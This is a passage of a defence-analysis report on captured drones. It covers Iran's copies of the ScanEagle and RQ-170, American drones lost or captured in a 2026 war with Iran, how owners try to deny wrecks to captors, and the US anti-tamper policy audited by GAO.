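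The US Navy said it could account for all its drones in the region. But several countries fly ScanEagles, and a White House spokesman could not rule out that one had dropped into the Gulf earlier and been picked up. A Pentagon spokesman thought it "highly improbable" that Iran could get useful intelligence from such an unsophisticated drone, according to Times Aerospace's *Iran's captured UAV is confirmed as a US-built ScanEagle*.

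Thirteen days after the announcement, Fadavi said that Iran had a ScanEagle production line (sUAS News, *ScamEagles, Iran releases images of copycat production line*, 2013). Thirteen days is too short to study an aircraft and set up a factory for it. General Hajizadeh explained that Iran had captured a similar drone before and had already copied it, according to a statement reprinted in Asian Defence News (2013). If so, the interval between capture and production is unknown, because his account does not include the date of the earlier capture.

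Iran published photographs of the production line in February 2013. StrategyPage's *The Iranian ScanEagle Scam* (2013) questioned this evidence, pointing out that the pictures showed no finished drones and that Iran had doctored photographs before. It added that the ScanEagle was a commercial product with no classified parts, so Iran could have imitated it without having one.

Iran did later produce a real drone, though the doubts about the factory were reasonable. In September 2013 the Iranian army received the Yasir, a ScanEagle with a different tail. Iran displayed several, some of them packed in suitcases, and the next month gave one to the head of the Russian air force. The Moscow Times' *Iran Presents Reproduced US Drone to Russia* quotes an Iranian commander calling the drone a "symbol of the technical capabilities of the Islamic Iran". Syrian government forces were flying Yasirs over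 Damascus by the end of that year, and Iran later supplied them to militias in Iraq.

Iran had therefore copied most of the shape and produced mechanical parts good enough for war. There is no comparable evidence for the electronics, and Iran would have had little need to copy them, since a small surveillance drone can work with a commercial camera and autopilot. StrategyPage may be right that Iran, which had been building drones since the 1980s, could have managed without an American example. A working ScanEagle would still have saved time, because Iran could measure the proportions of wing, engine and fuel that keep such a small aircraft in the air all day, and anti-tamper protection could not have hidden them.

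### The drones shaped like the Sentinel

Copying the Sentinel was a much more ambitious project. Hajizadeh said in April 2012 that Iran was already building a copy, according to Air Recognition's *Iranian drone shot down a copy of the CIA's RQ-170 Sentinel*. In May 2014 the Revolutionary Guards showed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, what they called a finished copy. Iran Times (2014) found the claim reasonable for the drone's exterior. However, nobody could check the electronics, and the Guards did not say whether they had tried to reproduce the rubbery coating that absorbs radar. Defence industry sources told the US Naval Institute that the copy was a crude fake, according to Fox News' *Iran's drone clone latest in long line of fakes, experts say*.

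Iran announced a first flight on November 10, 2014, just under three years after the capture, and state television broadcast a video. Carey (2014), in *Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone*, reports that Hajizadeh promised at least four would be in operation by the following March. Iranian media described the design as a mixture of American and Iranian ideas, with bombs added.

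An aerospace engineer familiar with the Sentinel examined the video for The National Interest's *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?*. Iran had described a 60 percent scale prototype, which would have a wingspan of about 40 feet, but the engineer thought the aircraft in the video looked more like a one-fifth scale model, which would span about 13 feet. It rocked from side to side too quickly for a large aircraft. A light civilian helicopter also kept up with it at what he judged to be 80 or 90 knots. The low speed is weaker evidence, because a cautious crew might fly any new aircraft slowly.

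People had good reason to be suspicious of Iran's replica drone. In 2013, Iran had presented a "stealth fighter" so small that the pilot barely fitted into the cockpit. A Pentagon spokesman said of the drone that there was "no way it matches American technology" but offered no evidence, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Pentagon Downplays Iranian Replica Drone After First Flight*.

Iran developed two related designs. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, told Defense News (2018) that the Shahed 171, also called the Simorgh, was supposed to be a reconnaissance jet. The Saegheh, which Iran unveiled in 2016, had a similar shape but a piston engine and a propeller. Janes' *Iran unveils new version of armed stealth UAV* describes the Saegheh as a simplified version. Iran displayed one with four missiles hanging underneath, which would make it much easier to see on radar. It had no apparent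 means of aiming them. The Saegheh-2, displayed in January 2019, had an internal weapons bay and a small camera unit under the nose that might be able to mark targets for guided weapons.

### The drone that Israel shot down

On February 10, 2018, an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had flown from central Syria through Jordanian airspace. The Israelis recovered the wreckage, which gave people outside Iran a rare chance to examine the copy.

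Brigadier General Tomer Bar, chief of staff of the Israeli Air Force, said two days later that the drone was a copy of the Sentinel that Iran had captured in 2011. "They more or less duplicated it", he told reporters, but he would not say how good the copy was. He identified the drone as a Shahed 171. Another Israeli spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, also called it a copy but could not confirm the exact model because the debris was still being examined. Outside experts thought its shape strongly resembled the Saegheh, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the University of Plymouth's *The Drone Shot Down by Israel Was an Iranian Copy* (2018). Iran called the Israeli account "ridiculous", according to Arab News' *Israel says intercepted Iranian drone was copy of US craft* (2018).

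Inbar doubted that the drone was jet-powered, because the Israeli video didn't show the trail of hot air that a jet normally leaves. If he was right, the drone had the Sentinel's outline but a propeller engine, so "duplicated" is too strong.

Bar's statement is credible because Israel had the wreck, but he did not tell reporters the most important detail, whether the flight computer, the radio or the skin came from the American design. Israel also had some reason to make its opponent look formidable, and perhaps to keep quiet about anything useful it found.

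The interception is also poor evidence about the drone's stealth. Israeli officers said they had followed it from its take-off in Syria, and an aircraft is much easier to find on radar if you already know where it is. Inbar thought the interception showed that Iran needed to improve its stealth.

The wreck shows that within a little over six years of the capture, Iran had a Sentinel-shaped drone that it was willing to send into defended airspace. The drone it displayed in 2014 may have been a fake, as critics said, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no real aircraft would follow.

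Iran copied the Sentinel's shape at a reduced size. Published specifications give the Saegheh a wingspan of about 24 feet, little more than a third of the Sentinel's. Its mechanical parts work but differ from the original's, most obviously in the versions with propellers. The jet version has a stated top speed of about 350 km/h, less than half that of the WZ-5, which first flew four decades earlier. Public evidence does not show that Iran copied the Sentinel's electronics, materials or manufacturing methods.

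### Did Iran decode the Sentinel's data?

Iran claimed to have built more than a lookalike. In the May 2014 broadcast, an officer said Iranian engineers had succeeded in "breaking the drone's secrets and copying them" (TheBlaze, *Iran Says It Has Copied a Captured U.S. Drone*, 2014). US military officials had said after the capture that Iran lacked the technology to do this.

The claim makes no distinction between the drone's recordings, its flight software, and the software in its sensors and radios. The last would be the most useful for countermeasures. Each may have its own encryption, or none. The video Iran broadcast in 2013 would at most prove access to recordings.

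Iran's own drones provide little support for anything beyond that. A tailless aircraft needs constant correction to keep it pointing straight, so Iran must have had suitable flight software, but hobbyists fly small tailless aircraft with shop-bought autopilots, so the software didn't have to come from the Sentinel. The first Saegheh on display had no visible targeting system. The National Interest's *Iranian Drone Power* adds that all or most of Iran's modern drones still lacked the satellite links needed for long-distance control. If Iranian engineers had mastered the Sentinel's electronics, one might expect better targeting or communications.

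This argument from silence has limits. Engineers may understand a radio but be unable to make its chips. Iran might also have passed what it learned to Russia or China, or used it only to improve its air defences. Iran most likely recovered some recordings and exaggerated the rest, but a successful attack on the software would look much the same to outsiders.

### Why an example is not enough

A captor can measure every part of a wreck and still be unable to make the parts. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that imitating the best ones is much harder now than a century ago. They are responding to the common view that latecomers can catch up cheaply by using other countries' research.

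Jet engines are Andrea and Mauro Gilli's clearest example of technology that is hard to copy from captured hardware. A captor can find out which metals are in a turbine blade, but the blade's strength also depends on how the maker cast and cooled it, which the finished part only partly reveals. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that China had worked on one class of engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade. He said China's most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers had not worked out why.

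Tolerances are another obstacle. A tolerance is the amount by which a part may differ from its intended size and still work. A captor who measures a 0.50 mm cooling hole in an engine still doesn't know whether a 0.52 mm hole would also work or would melt the blade. With several wrecks he can see how much the holes vary, but he still hasn't seen the ones the factory rejected. Gilli's list of small errors that can ruin a weapon includes impurities in a casting, slight changes in the chemistry of a rubber seal, and the wrong water for rinsing a new weld.

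The parts also have to work together. Even a flawless part may corrode because of the metal next to it, so replacing one part with a local substitute can create a fault in another. The Chinese engineers who mixed American and Chinese parts in a Firebee had a mild form of this problem. It would be far worse in a stealth aircraft with thousands more parts.

Much of the knowledge needed to copy an advanced drone is tacit, meaning that skilled people learn it through practice and have never fully written it down. It is also spread among thousands of designers, machinists and managers. Stolen blueprints and captured aircraft don't reveal most of it. Andrea Gilli thought 3D printing would help copy some components but not whole engines or radars.

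The best-known counterexample is the Tu-4, the bomber that later carried the WZ-5. In 1944 the Soviet Union impounded an American B-29 after an emergency landing, and it later held three of them. Its engineers had an almost exact copy flying in public by August 1947, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Could Iran copy the 'beast'?* recounts. The Gillis think that Soviet successes of that period owed much to simpler technology, and that by the 1970s copying no longer allowed the Soviet Union to keep pace with American weapons. The Soviet Union was also a large industrial power that already built bombers, and Stalin was pressing for results.

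The argument fits what Iran did with the Sentinel, though Iran may not have been trying to match the aircraft. It may have chosen some of the differences that look like failures. A propeller engine is cheap and easy to maintain, and a small armed drone may have suited Iran better than a large unarmed one.

The Gillis were less convincing about drones in general. Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away, shortly before cheap drones became central to the war in Ukraine. The best aircraft are hard to match, but that gives little protection when a captor needs only something good enough. The American military itself later copied Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone.

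The difficulty of manufacturing the Sentinel's most advanced parts probably delayed copying by years, even without anti-tamper protection. That difficulty does not protect software or an AI model's weights, because neither needs a foundry and copied weights run as well as the originals.

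## American drones captured in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. A ceasefire in April slowed the fighting, but some strikes resumed within weeks, and by early October the US military had lost about fifty aerial drones and at least one underwater drone. The losses included Reapers, which cost tens of millions of dollars each and whose wreckage Iran has displayed. They also included a $35,000 attack drone and a robot submarine, both of which others obtained nearly intact.

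The evidence for these losses is uneven. Named American spokesmen confirmed some, unnamed officials described others to reporters, and Iran is the only source for a few.

### At least 45 Reapers

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that can watch an area for many hours and fire missiles at targets. Three US officials said in August that the military had lost at least 45 of them in the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones*. Before the war the Air Force had about 165 and the Marine Corps 20, so the losses come to about a quarter of the fleet. A Reaper costs between $30 million and $50 million, depending on its sensors and weapons, so 45 of them are worth more than $1.3 billion even at the lower price.

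The Pentagon declined to comment on the figure, but Air Force general David Tabor had told the Senate in May that about 135 Reapers remained. If he was counting only the Air Force's Reapers, that fleet had shrunk by about 30, which is consistent with a total of 45 in August. If he was also counting the Marines' Reapers, the combined fleet had already shrunk by 50, more than the 45 officials counted in August.

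The August figure is still the latest. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, repeats it, though the true number may well be higher by now. The report also lists three MQ-1s, an older and smaller family of armed drones, and one MQ-4C Triton, a high-altitude surveillance drone. In total, drones make up 49 of the 81 American aircraft it lists as lost or damaged. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed one of the MQ-1 losses on May 31. Unnamed officials told reporters about the other two.

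Iran has claimed further successes that Washington has not confirmed. Outlook India's *What Is 'Arash-e Kamangir'?* describes Iran's claim that a new air defence system of its own had brought down a Reaper. The claim is believable because Reapers are slow and have little protection against missiles, but for the same reason, bringing one down would prove little about the new system.

A fourth official told reporters that Iran and its allies had not shot down every missing Reaper, and that some had crashed after their operators lost the communications link. A drone that crashes this way may be in better condition than one hit by a missile, which matters for capture resistance.

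The public counts do not distinguish between drones that Iran recovered and drones that sank or burned. Iran has displayed pieces of the drones, so it recovered at least some of the 45.

### What the wreckage reveals

In August, Iranian state media published pictures of an exhibition of wrecked aircraft in underground chambers. The Aviationist identified parts of an American F-15E fighter from its serial number, and also identified pieces of Reapers and MQ-1s. An Israeli Hermes 900 drone looked quite intact.

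One of the Reaper wrecks had a four-bladed propeller. The ordinary Reaper has three blades, while the extended-range version, which can fly for up to 34 hours, has four. Anyone who finds the propeller can tell, without a laboratory, which version was overhead and roughly how long it could have stayed there. Coatings and encryption could not have hidden this information.

The sensors, radios and processors would help Iran most, but the pictures do not show what condition they are in. Having many wrecks may make up for the damage to each one. Chinese engineers in the 1960s rebuilt an American Firebee from several wrecks, and a laboratory with many damaged Reapers can similarly look for one whose radio survived.

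Iran may have had a better specimen before the war began. Warrior Maven's *Iran Likely Acquired Largely "Intact" US Reaper Drone* reports that the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, obtained an almost undamaged Reaper on May 29, 2024. The report is thin, and Iran's access to the drone is an inference. But if it is right, Iranian engineers had nearly two years to study a whole Reaper, and the 2026 wrecks added less to their knowledge than one would expect from the number of wrecks.

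### LUCAS, an American copy of an Iranian drone

The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, is a small propeller drone that flies into its target and explodes. The United States copied it from Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has launched in the thousands at Ukraine.

Accounts of how the United States got a Shahed differ slightly. The EurAsian Times' *U.S. “Indispensable” Drones Give Iran a Taste of Its Own Medicine* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, as saying, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America". In *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*, Altman (2026) asked Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official until 2024, when the United States first obtained a Shahed from Ukraine, and he said early 2024. Both men could be right if Ukrainians recovered the drone and Cooper's "we" included them,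 or if the United States had more than one.

Horowitz's office took up the idea of an American version of the Shahed in May 2024. By his account, nobody objected, but nobody had budgeted for it, and his office had to persuade several parts of the Pentagon to find what he remembers as tens of millions of dollars. SpektreWorks, the small Arizona company that makes the American drone, LUCAS, also sold a target drone that imitated the Shahed so that air defence crews could practise against it. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) describes LUCAS as a spin-off of that target.

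The Pentagon showed LUCAS to the public in July 2025, had a unit in the Middle East by that December, and used the drone on the first day of the war. The United States took about two years to go from getting a Shahed to using LUCAS in combat, while China took roughly ten years from starting work on its version of the Firebee to using it in combat.

The Americans had a much easier job copying the Shahed. Its attraction is that a manufacturer can build it with ordinary commercial methods, so there were no turbine blades or radar-absorbing skins to reproduce. The Americans also seem to have kept only the shape and the idea and designed much of the rest themselves. Sandboxx, a military news site, describes the work as reverse engineering "component for component", but a part-by-part copy would weigh about the same as the original. The SpektreWorks target drone weighs at most 180 pounds at take-off,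 which Simkins calls significantly lighter than the Iranian drone.

Defence analysts believe Iran's Shahed is itself derived from Israel's Harpy, an attack drone that several countries have imitated, according to The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026). Sandboxx adds that a British research group traced the Shahed's engine to German technology stolen about two decades earlier.

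### The LUCAS that came down in Iraq

On March 2, two days after LUCAS first saw combat, pictures appeared online of people in Iraq with one that had crashed but was almost undamaged. OSMP (2026), an archive of munition photographs from the war, lists the drone as a LUCAS. The evidence comes from the pictures, not from a statement by either government, and they do not show who has the drone now. Iran-backed militias operate in Iraq, so it could easily have reached Tehran.

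A drone meant to explode on arrival destroys itself only if it reaches its target or something else sets off the warhead. The drone in Iraq was nearly whole, so if it carried a warhead, the warhead had not gone off.

A white square antenna was hanging from the wreck by a cable. OSMP's analysts thought it looked like a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* compares the two versions of LUCAS that the Pentagon has shown. The plain version suits fixed targets. The other has a camera on a movable mount and a satellite link, so a distant operator can watch the video and change the target in flight. It can also relay orders by short-range radio to plain drones flying nearby. The drone in Iraq had a satellite terminal, so whoever took it got the more valuable version.

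It is less clear which network the drone used. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied to the pictures that the company's terms forbid using commercial Starlink on weapons, and that the US government operates a separate network called Starshield. Reuters later reported that the monthly charge for each terminal had risen from $5,000 to $25,000. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* links the rise to a switch from commercial Starlink to Starshield after the war started. If so, the drone in Iraq may have been on the commercial network. A Pentagon spokesman said the Reuters report was "simply not based in reality".

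### What Iran can learn from a copy of its own drone

Iran can learn little from the airframe because it had the design first. Its engineers already know how a drone of that shape flies, how it looks on radar and how easily a gun can hit it. They might learn a cheaper way to make a part or a way to save weight, but American planners could easily accept that loss.

Russian military commentators immediately noticed the Starlink terminal that the Americans had added to LUCAS. Some warned that its narrow beam and resistance to interference would make the drone almost impossible to jam by conventional means, according to DroneXL's *LUCAS Drone's Starlink Terminal Alarms Russian Military Analysts* (2026). A captor can test this by feeding the terminal noise of different strengths from different directions and recording when it loses the signal. But Starlink terminals are a mass-market product and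 Russian forces have used them for years, so Iran did not need a crashed drone to run the test unless the military version is different inside.

The satellite terminal also has a form of capture resistance that does not depend on coatings or sensors, because it works only while the network operator lets it connect. Earlier in 2026 SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals, and Russian units that depended on them had to find replacements quickly. The operator can likewise refuse service to a missing terminal, so that a captor can study the hardware but cannot use the link.

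The short-range radio that connects the drones to each other may be a weaker point. If every LUCAS uses the same key to recognise its neighbours, a captor who extracts the key from one drone could listen to the whole group or send it false messages. If the key changes with each mission, one taken from a crashed drone would not work on later missions. It is not publicly known which method LUCAS uses. Even without a key, an enemy can identify the hub drones by their square antennas and shoot them down first.

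No public source describes any anti-tamper protection on LUCAS. Sandboxx says only that it is not fully clear how the Americans made the drone more effective and secure than the Shahed. The lack of public information is only weak evidence that protection is missing, since the Pentagon usually keeps such measures secret. The electronics of the drone in Iraq were not visibly destroyed, but a photograph would not show whether a circuit had wiped a key.

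### The underwater drone

On September 8, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released pictures of a crane lifting a dark, torpedo-like vehicle from the water. They said their navy had captured it at dawn at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* (2026) quotes them as calling the capture a "complex intelligence and operational action".

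The vehicle was a Dive-LD, made by the American defence company Anduril. It is 19 feet long, weighs nearly three tons, can dive to 6,000 metres and can stay out for about ten days. The Navy received its first in April 2025. Naval News' *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* identified it on the day from its rudders, fastenings and small transparent mast. Anduril confirmed that it had lost one in the region, and the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, wrote of its "capture". The evidence for this loss is much stronger than for the one in Iraq.

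How Iran got the drone is still disputed. Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, said it had malfunctioned more than a day before the capture, and Navy officials described it as "dead in the water", according to Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026). By this account, the Guards picked up a drone that was already adrift.

On September 6 the Guards had announced an attack on an American unmanned submarine that was trying to enter the strait. An attack that day could have caused what the Navy called a malfunction "more than a day" before the 8th. But Binnie, in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, points out that the Guards did not link the attack to the capture. If they had disabled the submarine as well as collected it, they would have had every reason to boast about it, so a breakdown is more likely.

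The breakdown was embarrassing for Anduril, which had advertised the Dive-LD as "the most reliable and flexible" large vehicle of its type. The company replied that this one had already worked for thousands of hours over several months. The Navy and the company can both be right, since any machine fails eventually. To judge the model's reliability, one would need to know how many breakdowns the whole fleet has had, as well as how long this vehicle worked.

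### Was there anything sensitive on board?

Hawkins called the drone "an older model" and said that it had gathered no sensitive data and had no "classified sonar or radar equipment". The type had been in Navy service for less than a year and a half, so "older" can't mean very old. Hawkins did not mention the navigation system, the communications equipment, the control software or the hull.

The drone's data may also have been useful to Iran. A US official told TWZ that the drone had been surveying the waters of the region. American forces had spent months clearing Iranian mines from the strait and guiding merchant ships along the coast of Oman, and TWZ notes that accurate maps of the seabed would help with both. If the drone's memory was readable, it could have shown Iran which areas the Americans had searched and perhaps which they had not. Press TV's *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026)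 lists navigation data and seabed intelligence among the gains, but Press TV is Iranian state television and would have claimed this regardless of what the memory contained.

Hawkins's description could still be accurate by the Pentagon's definitions, because a survey record, like a drone's route, would probably not count as critical program information.

Most outside analysts think the drone's mechanical systems are more vulnerable to reverse-engineering than its software. Bryan Clark, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems", but that the software had built-in defences. Farzin Nadimi, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, thought the drone could help the Guards improve their own designs.

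The machinery may be of limited value to its captors. In a separate article, Sandboxx puts the price at about $2.5 million and says the vehicle uses as many off-the-shelf parts as possible, with 3D printing for most of the rest. Specialists are more interested in the printed hull. *Iran Captures Anduril 3D Printed Underwater Drone* predicts that Chinese engineers will want to know which fibres, polymers and resins Anduril chose and how well they have lasted. A laboratory can identify the materials from a sample. Finding the printing temperatures and speeds that produce a sound hull would take longer, for the same reasons that captured jet engines are hard to copy.

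TWZ expects that Iran might share the drone with Beijing or Moscow. China could probably do more with it than Iran could, since the Chinese navy has a large underwater drone programme. The capture may also affect Australia, for which Anduril builds a larger submarine drone called Ghost Shark. Anduril used the Dive-LD as the test vehicle for Ghost Shark, so any component or software the two share is now at risk in both.

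Clark's remark about software is one of the few public hints of anti-tamper protection on any American drone lost in this war, but he gave no details. Sandboxx wrote that Iran might learn something about Lattice, Anduril's AI software for commanding groups of machines, but noted that most of it runs elsewhere, out of Iran's reach.

The Iranian embassy in Ghana joked on social media that the submarine was "still blinking like an idiot" when the Guards found it. A joke is poor evidence, but if the submarine really was blinking, it still had power. A protective circuit could then still have wiped its keys, but the captors could also have examined a running computer, which may hold encryption keys in its working memory.

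### Bombing the wreck

When a drone comes down in enemy territory, its owners can try to destroy it from the air. The Aviationist says that forces often bomb downed aircraft that may contain sensitive equipment, and that US forces probably did so in Iran, but it doesn't name any drone as an example.

The best-documented case of US forces destroying their own aircraft in this war involved crewed aircraft. In April, American troops went into Iran to rescue an F-15E crew, and some of their aircraft got stuck at a makeshift landing ground. The troops destroyed two MC-130J transports and four AH-6 helicopters rather than leave them behind, but the exhibition in August reportedly included remains of the transports.

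The nearest public case involving a drone comes from earlier Iranian television and news footage. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who also claimed to have decoded the RQ-170, said that Iran had taken control of seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019) describes the supporting video published by the news agency Fars. It appears to show a surveillance flight, then a drone crash-landing, and then an airstrike destroying a drone. If the last two scenes show the same aircraft, the natural reading is that the Americans bombed their own drone to keep it from being studied. The video is only suggestive, because it came from Iran, which offered it as proof that it had taken control of American drones.

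If Iran was watching a real video feed from the drone, it already had some of the intelligence before any bomb fell, and bombing could not undo that. Bellingcat estimates that the US did not finish encrypting the video from all its Predators and Reapers until about 2014.

Forces also have to know where a wreck is before they can bomb it. Nobody destroyed the Dive-LD, which TWZ took as a sign that American forces had completely lost track of it. They may have, but they may instead have known roughly where it was and decided it was not worth destroying. In 2011 Washington held back from bombing the RQ-170 because a strike might have started a war. By September 2026 American aircraft were already attacking Iranian ships, so that reason mostly no longer applied.

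### Reaching it first

On August 29, 2022, an Iranian naval vessel in the Gulf began towing an American Saildrone. A Saildrone is an unmanned boat with a rigid sail. It carries cameras, radar and other sensors and can stay at sea for months. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and Iran gave up the boat. A few days later, Iranian forces briefly seized two more in the Red Sea.

Popular Science's *What is a Saildrone?* quotes a 2022 Navy statement that the drone used commercially available technology and stored no sensitive or classified information. The Navy still sent a warship to recover it. The Navy made nearly the same claim about the Dive-LD in 2026, when Iran reached the drone first. An official statement that a lost drone is harmless is therefore weak evidence of how much the military wanted it back. Such a statement is easy to make and reduces the captor's prestige whether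 or not it is true.

The Saildrone was easy to recover because it was floating in plain view in peacetime, with American ships close by. When a drone fails in a war zone, perhaps under water, its owners have much less time to recover it, and the attempt puts rescuers in the kind of danger that drones are meant to spare people.

The United States has recovered a captured drone at least once by asking for it back. In December 2016, China seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea. The Pentagon demanded its return, and China agreed within two days, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). The glider had been measuring properties of the water such as salinity. China gave up little by returning the glider and could examine it first.

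### Erasing it from a distance

Operators can remotely wipe a drone they are about to lose if they still have a link to it. On March 14, 2023, a Russian fighter collided with a Reaper over the Black Sea and damaged its propeller, and the American crew had to ditch the drone in the water. US officials told CNN that the operators had wiped the drone's sensitive software before it crashed. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said he was confident that nothing of value was left. Russian ships reached the area soon afterwards and reportedly picked up a few small pieces.

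Outsiders can't check how thorough the erasure was. It also helped that the wreck sank in water that Milley put at 4,000 to 5,000 feet deep. Remote erasure is the best remedy available for keys, programs and recordings, since it takes effect in seconds and puts nobody at risk.

A remote order requires a working link, power, a computer that can still carry it out, and an operator who realises in time that the drone is lost. The Black Sea crew had all of these because the collision damaged the propeller but not the radio. The Reapers that crashed in 2026 after their links failed could not have received such an order. The Dive-LD could not have received one while submerged, because seawater blocks ordinary radio signals. On the surface, it might have received one through its mast if the malfunction had left the radio and power supply working.

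A drone can instead erase itself when it has received no signal for a set time, but choosing the time is hard. The Guards had the Dive-LD a little over a day after it failed, so a timer would have had to run out within about 24 hours to erase the drone before its capture. A vehicle designed to spend ten days at sea with little human attention may go a day without contact on a normal mission, and the timer would then disable a working drone. Designers could make the drone erase itself when someone lifts it out of the water, but its own crew does that at the end of every trip. The crew would need a way to prevent the erasure, such as a coded signal, and a captor would then look for the code.

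### Drones that the Pentagon expects to lose

After the capture, Anduril said it had planned for such a loss. The company called the Dive-LD "attritable", a military term for equipment cheap enough to lose, and Luckey wrote that the drone was meant for places where capture is "an expected possibility". The Pentagon now wants more of its drones to be attritable.

In July 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose cheaper drones that could do the Reaper's work. Its notice, quoted in Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026), called dependence on aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against enemies with cheap air defences. The new drones should be able to overwhelm those defences even while the enemy shoots many down. Bloomberg Government's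 *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also plans to mass-produce LUCAS. Because the government owns the design, several manufacturers can build the drone at once, but more companies will then hold files worth stealing.

One Reaper at $30 million costs as much as about 850 LUCAS drones at $35,000 each, or 500 if each also needs a $25,000 satellite connection. With the cheaper drones, losing any single aircraft does little harm, but the enemy will find far more of them on the ground.

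Some expendable drones contain almost nothing worth protecting. In late October Iran claimed to have recovered an intact American target drone. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests that the Americans could use such a drone to provoke Iranian air defences and gather intelligence on them. A decoy like that can work with a simple autopilot and an engine.

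Future LUCAS drones may carry decision-making software that an enemy could capture. In May the Pentagon chose Shield AI's Hivemind software to let groups of LUCAS drones work together under a single human operator. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026), the company says the drones will be able to "sense, decide, and act independently", including where communications are poor, and planned a demonstration for the autumn. A Reaper's crew makes its decisions at a ground station that the enemy is unlikely to capture, but a LUCAS that decides for itself has to carry the software to do so, in an airframe that costs less than a new pickup truck. The drone that people in Iraq found in March came down before the Pentagon chose Hivemind, but a later one could land just as gently with that software on board.

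## US anti-tamper policy and the two audits that tested it

Whether a future LUCAS protects its software from a captor depends mostly on its program manager. Program managers are responsible for a system's cost, schedule and performance, and since 1999 they have also been responsible for deciding what anti-tamper protection it gets. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined how they were carrying out this duty in 2004 and 2008. It found managers who were unsure what to protect, how much protection to buy and where the money would come from.

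### Three memoranda

On February 4, 1999, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons directed each military service, in a memorandum, to start using anti-tamper techniques. A memorandum in 2000 required programmes to check routinely throughout a weapon's development whether it contained "critical technologies" (roughly what the Pentagon now calls critical program information) and whether these needed protection. On January 5, 2001, another memorandum made the Air Force the "executive agent" for anti-tamper protection, which meant it would run the policy for all the services.

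At the time of the first audit, the new office had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year, which it spent on running the policy and researching general-purpose techniques. The services had to pay to protect their own weapons.

The guidelines that came with the 2000 memorandum applied to new programmes, upgrades of existing weapons and anything sold abroad. They generally excluded weapons already well into development or in production. The RQ-170 first flew in December 2005, so it was probably new enough to be covered. Coverage did not guarantee protection, because a manager could follow the policy and still decide that a weapon needed none.

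### How a program manager decides

*Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023), a later briefing by the Pentagon's anti-tamper director, breaks the process into six questions. Officials ask what capabilities the forces need, what needs protection, how much protection it needs, how to provide it, whether the protection is good enough, and whether they can field or export the weapon.

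Suppose the Plover, the imaginary drone with the frequency-hopping radio, is still being designed. Its manager first has engineers identify the critical program information, which here is the hopping rule and the recognition software. If they found none, the anti-tamper process would end.

The manager then asks intelligence agencies which countries want this technology and how good they are at reverse engineering. The answers and the damage a compromise would do help determine how much protection each item needs. The manager chooses techniques with help from contractors, government laboratories and the National Security Agency.

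The choices go into an anti-tamper plan, which begins as a concept and becomes more detailed as the design does. The Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) requires a headquarters office to review the plan before each of three milestones, at which senior officials decide whether the programme may mature its technology, begin full development or start production. Specialists from outside the programme evaluate the protection once it exists. The plan becomes an appendix to the programme protection plan, which also covers the drone's other security measures.

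### Who can overrule the manager

The main check on the manager is the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may enter its next phase. This official normally approves the protection plan too, although the under secretary for research and engineering does so for the largest programmes. Either can send a weak plan back. But Woods lists cost, schedule and performance as the "driving factors" for the milestone decision authority, and the manager already worries about these.

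According to Woods, the outside specialists' report goes to the programme "to support risk acceptance", which means it helps officials decide whether to accept any remaining weaknesses. The specialists have no veto, so an official who reads that a captor could extract the Plover's hopping rule in a year may still approve production.

Exports get more scrutiny. A Pentagon committee on stealth technology reviews foreign sales that involve it. In the early 2000s, the committee told two managers to reconsider their claims that their systems contained no critical technologies, and to apply protection. When GAO reported, one manager was still working out which technologies were critical, and the other was adding protection as a condition of export.

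Being stricter about exports makes some sense, since a foreign customer is certain to obtain the weapon, while an enemy may never capture one. The argument is weaker for drones that fly over hostile territory, because a fleet of them is likely to lose some aircraft eventually, and the people who check exports may never look at the version that American forces fly.

### The 2004 audit

The Senate ordered the first audit. Between February and August 2003 the auditors interviewed officials from 17 programmes, 12 of which reported having critical technologies. They chose six of those 12 for detailed study, looking for weapons at different stages of development and, where possible, at greater risk of exploitation.

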